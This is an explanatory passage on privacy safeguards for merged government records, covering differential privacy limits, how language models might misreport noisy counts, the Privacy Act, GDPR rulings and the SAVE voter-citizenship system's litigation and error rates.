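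Answering questions from a fixed release uses no privacy budget, although updating the release does. An operator could therefore send each question to the release first and use the live budget only for questions the release can't answer. For a public website, where one person can open many accounts, the fixed release is the safer choice. A gate is better suited to a small number of identified officials with unpredictable questions, and a closed environment is better suited to research that needs exact records.

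### Putting a noisy number into words

A live answer can mislead people even when the gate works correctly. Suppose the gate reports each count with a margin of 20 that covers the true figure 95% of the time. A language model could make several mistakes when it turns that result into a sentence.

| Result from the gate | What the model might write | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 131 people | "Exactly 131 people" | The true figure could easily be 115 or 145 |
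| 118 last year, 131 this year | "The number rose by 11%" | The difference has a margin of about 28 |
| 70 men, 66 women, 131 in total | "Five people appear in both groups" | Each count has its own noise |
| −4 people in a village | "Nobody in the village" | The true figure could be as high as 16 |

These mistakes don't reduce privacy any further, but an official might cut a village's support because of the last one. The operator can prevent most of them by having ordinary software write the number, the margin and any comparison, while the model explains only the subject.

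The margin accounts for the noise but not for the risk that the model wrote the wrong query. "131, give or take 20" would look just as trustworthy if the query had mistakenly counted everyone who had ever owed tax. The system should therefore show a plain description of what it counted beside the number, such as "residents who received disability benefit on 1 March and had overdue tax on that date". Ordinary software should generate that description from the query, because a model that misread the question might also misdescribe what it counted.

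## What protects people when the question is about a named individual?

A benefits officer who asks whether a named woman already claims disability benefit needs the true answer about her. Suppression, coarsening and noise withhold or blur that answer, so for such questions people depend instead on rules about who may ask, for what purpose, and what happens when a record is wrong. SAVE, the federal system that checks whether voters are US citizens, has recently been a large test of those rules.

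### Why noise can't answer the question

Differential privacy requires any answer to be nearly as likely without a person's record as with it. Suppose the system answers only "yes" or "no", and treats a missing record like a "no". If it is right with probability *p* in either case, it returns "yes" with probability *p* when she claims and 1 − *p* when it has no record of her. The definition then requires

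*p* ≤ e^ε × (1 − *p*), which means *p* ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

These are the same limits as for a suspicion that starts at 50%, so the answer can be right at most 52.5% of the time with ε = 0.1 and 73% with ε = 1. At 73%, the system would give the wrong answer for 269 of every 1,000 applicants. Cutting that to one in 1,000 would require an ε of about 6.9. A curious neighbour who asked the same question would then be as sure of the answer as the officer.

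The noisy answers are still useful for groups. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants claim the benefit, a system with ε = 1 returns about 408 yeses. A statistician who knows the error rate can use that count to estimate the true number, typically to within about 30.

Many of the benefits that Ellison and others expect from merged databases depend on answers about individuals. A ministry could use noisy counts to find the region with the most double claims, but an official has to open a claimant's file before stopping a payment. Similarly, a doctor needs to know the allergies of the patient being treated, which noisy counts can't provide.

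### Controls on looking someone up

Suppose a benefits officer wants to know whether a claimant has a second income. A **purpose limit** might let the officer use tax records to check the claim but not to find the claimant's address for immigration officers. **Role-based access** might let the officer see only the records of claimants on their own caseload. Policy views like those in *PIMENTO* can enforce both limits in the database itself.

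Neither control stops an official from misusing a file they are allowed to open. **Query logs** help detect such misuse by recording who opened which record, when and why. If auditors check a random 1% of lookups, they have a 1% chance of seeing an official's single search for a former husband, but a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 improper searches. Random checks are therefore better at catching repeated misuse than a single improper search. Software can help find single searches by flagging lookups of people who share the official's address or have no open case. Residents can also help detect misuse in Estonia, where a data tracker shows them which institutions have looked up their records in several state databases.

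With a language model, the log also has to include every query the model ran, every record it read, and the official who asked. If the model uses a shared account, the database can't identify that official.

The remaining safeguards deal with wrong records. Through notice, people learn what information an agency holds about them and how the agency uses it. Correction lets them fix mistakes, and human review means that a person examines the record before a decision is made. Review works only if the reviewer has other evidence, because someone who sees only the wrong record will reach the same wrong conclusion.

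### The Privacy Act of 1974

The main US law on federal records was a response to an earlier plan for a merged database. In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine agencies' records and probably identify people by Social Security number. The proposal caused a public outcry that led to the law, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the June ruling against SAVE by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

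| Rule | What federal agencies must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Share records only with consent or under an exception, such as a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting them | Agencies write their own lists of routine uses |
| Accuracy | Keep records accurate and complete enough to be fair to the person | Records that are fair for one use may be unfair for another |
| Notice | Describe each system publicly, and announce new uses 30 days ahead | Few people read the *Federal Register*, where the notices appear |
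| Correction | Let people see their records and contest mistakes | People have to know that there is a mistake |
| Matching | Sign a written agreement first, and verify a match independently before acting against someone | The rules mainly cover federal benefits and payrolls |

Congress added the matching rules to the Privacy Act in 1988. They come closest to the protection a merged database needs, because they require a second source of evidence before an agency cuts off a payment. But Congress did not have voter rolls in mind when it defined a matching programme. The 1988 law also states that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" that merges agencies' records, but it does not forbid one, and another law could authorise it. The Privacy Act as a whole protects only citizens and permanent residents.

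### The wall around census data

Title 13, the law that governs the Census Bureau, allows the Bureau to use people's responses only for statistics. Only its sworn staff may see the responses, and staff who disclose one face up to five years in prison. The Bureau can use tax or benefit records to improve its statistics, but it can't answer questions about a named person, even from an agency with a good reason to ask. The law therefore prevents the government from putting census responses into a merged database that officials search by name.

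The confidentiality rule protects people only as long as Congress keeps it in force. In 1942 Congress suspended an earlier version of the rule for the war. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau then gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

### European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. It treats statistical reuse as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, so it distinguishes questions about groups from questions about individuals. A government can still reuse records for other purposes if it passes a law that is necessary and proportionate.

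European courts have applied similar principles to joined government records. In *Bara* (2015), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Romania's tax authority could not pass people's income data to the health insurance fund without telling them. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined agencies' records to select people for fraud investigations. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and objected that outsiders could not check how SyRI worked.

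The GDPR gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a benefits decision may still count as purely automated if a clerk nearly always accepts a model's finding that a claimant is ineligible.

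### How SAVE checks a person

SAVE began in 1986 as a way to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. Officials looked people up one at a time, normally by immigration number, and usually could not confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship. The version that DHS launched on 22 May 2025 added Social Security records, covered natural-born citizens and allowed bulk searches.

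The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and the government's appeal to the Supreme Court describe how the new version works.

1. A state uploads a spreadsheet of voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. DHS sends the data to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which reports whether each name, number and birth date matches its records, and whether those records list the person as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead.
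3. If the records match but don't confirm a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems.
4. If that fails too, an analyst searches by hand, using paper files if necessary.
5. SAVE either confirms that the voter is a citizen or tells the state to ask for more information or proof.

States also share their voter lists with the federal government through the check, and when a state supplies only part of a Social Security number, SSA sends DHS the whole number.

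SAVE is a matching system, not a language model. It compares fields and returns results in a fixed format, so it is a useful test of the safeguards without a model's mistakes.

### Citizens whom SAVE flagged

Many of SAVE's errors come from using records for a new purpose. People who get a Social Security number as immigrants and later become citizens don't have to report the change to SSA, because it may not affect their benefits. SSA warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own purposes but might not be current for others, and DHS warned of "incomplete or false results". J. Doe 6, a voter in the lawsuit, tried and failed to update their SSA record before the November 2025 elections.

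By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,300. The plaintiffs pointed out that the government had not published an error rate.

The best evidence on errors comes from Texas, which ran all 18 million of its voters through SAVE. It flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens, including 97 in Travis County. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reports that the county investigated and found that at least 10% of the 97, and probably up to 21%, were citizens. The Fulcrum reports that 11 had already provided proof of citizenship. The county's registrar concluded that SAVE "is not a reliable resource", while a spokeswoman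 for the Texas secretary of state called it "the preeminent data source on citizenship".

Both views can seem reasonable because they depend on different error rates. Suppose a county has a million voters, 80 of whom are not citizens. A system that flags all 80 and wrongly flags one citizen in 50,000 will flag about 100 people. It wrongly flags only about 20 of the million voters, but those 20 are a fifth of everyone it flags. The second rate matters more to someone who receives a letter demanding proof of citizenship. If Travis County's rate held everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged roughly 2,900 to 6,000 citizens, but 97 cases from one county are too little evidence to conclude that it does.

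Texas could have caught some of the errors by checking its own files. About a quarter of Travis County's flagged voters had registered at a driver's licence office, where Texas requires proof of citizenship, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Voter Citizenship Database Is ‘Flawed’ and Could Lead to Disenfranchisement*. Voting-rights groups sued the state in March 2026 for not checking its files (Contreras, 2026, *Voting rights groups sue Texas over removing voters flagged as potential noncitizens*). In July, the secretary of state told counties to reinstate any removed voters who had shown the licence office proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*).

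### The lawsuit

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. In November, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the system because the groups had not yet shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through the system, and some League members in Texas lost their registrations.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Federal district court in Washington | Struck down the new version of SAVE |
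| 7 July | Federal district court in Florida | Ordered DHS to restore access for four states, under an earlier settlement |
| 4 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refused, 2–1, to suspend the June ruling |
| 25 September | Supreme Court | Suspended the June ruling, so the system could resume |

The plaintiffs argued that Congress had never authorised a "master database of U.S. Citizens" and that the government lacked the data to build an accurate one. Sooknanan agreed that the overhaul was unlawful, holding that it broke the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records and the Privacy Act's limits on sharing. The agencies had also launched the system without first giving notice or a chance for public comment. DHS published its notice on 31 October 2025, more than five months later.

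In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Solicitor General Sauer argued for the government that states, not SAVE, decide who can vote, and that SAVE "never definitively asserts" that someone is not a citizen. He also argued that sharing data within the government does not injure anyone in a way that courts can remedy, and that the old version of SAVE was too limited to answer most of the states' requests.

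His point about the wording is accurate but gives voters little protection, because a failure to confirm citizenship predictably leads to a demand for proof. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court majority rejected his argument that nobody had been harmed enough to sue, finding that a Louisiana voter whose Social Security Administration record was out of date probably could sue.

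The majority still expected the government to win because of section 1373, a 1996 immigration law. It bars agencies and officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority took this to override the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by two other justices, replied in dissent that section 1373 restrains agencies and officials, but here Congress's own statutes impose the restriction. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because agencies restrict sharing by invoking such statutes.

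If the majority's reading is upheld in the full appeal, one clause in a later law will have removed most of the Privacy Act's protection for this kind of information. But section 1373 covers only citizenship and immigration status, so a government that wanted to join health and tax records would need other legal authority.

The June ruling had limited effect even while it was in force. States could keep investigating an estimated 24,000 voters whom SAVE had already flagged, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ruling that blocks use of SAVE system won’t help flagged voters* (2026). The administration also acknowledged that DHS officials were still using Social Security data "in certain cases" to investigate possible illegal voting.

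The Supreme Court's order remains in effect until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the justices have dealt with any further petition. As of 29 November, the docket showed no later entry. Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters from their rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. This limited the order's effect on the November midterms, but that period is now over. The administration can also use SAVE to build a list of adult citizens in every state. Trump ordered that project in March 2026, and it faces its own legal challenge.

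### What a language model would change

A SAVE user has to supply a list of people and a reason for checking them. A language model with access to the same records would allow much broader questions. SSA's files include places of birth, so a user with open access could ask the model for every voter in a county who was born in Mexico. This would select people by origin before anyone had a reason to doubt their citizenship. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit users to a few fixed types of question, which would remove most of the reason for having a model.

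A model could also guess facts that no record contains. If asked whether a woman is probably a citizen, it might infer an answer from her birthplace, her surname and the language of her letters. J. Doe 6 knew which entry was wrong, but a woman who lost a benefit because of such a guess would have no entry to correct. She might never learn of the guess unless the system had saved the answer and notified her.

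Finally, the model might turn "SAVE could not confirm that she is a citizen" into "she is not a citizen". Some citizens lost their registrations even with SAVE's more careful wording, and a fluent, definite sentence would give officials less reason to look further. As with noisy counts, ordinary software rather than the model should write the result. It should include the source and date, as in "Social Security record from 2009 lists her as a noncitizen; she may have been naturalised since".

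An agent could also help with the checking by searching state licence files for proof of citizenship before anyone sent a letter, which could have spared some of the Texas voters. Ordinary matching software could do the same with less access, because it would need only the licence number and a yes-or-no answer, while an agent might read the whole file.
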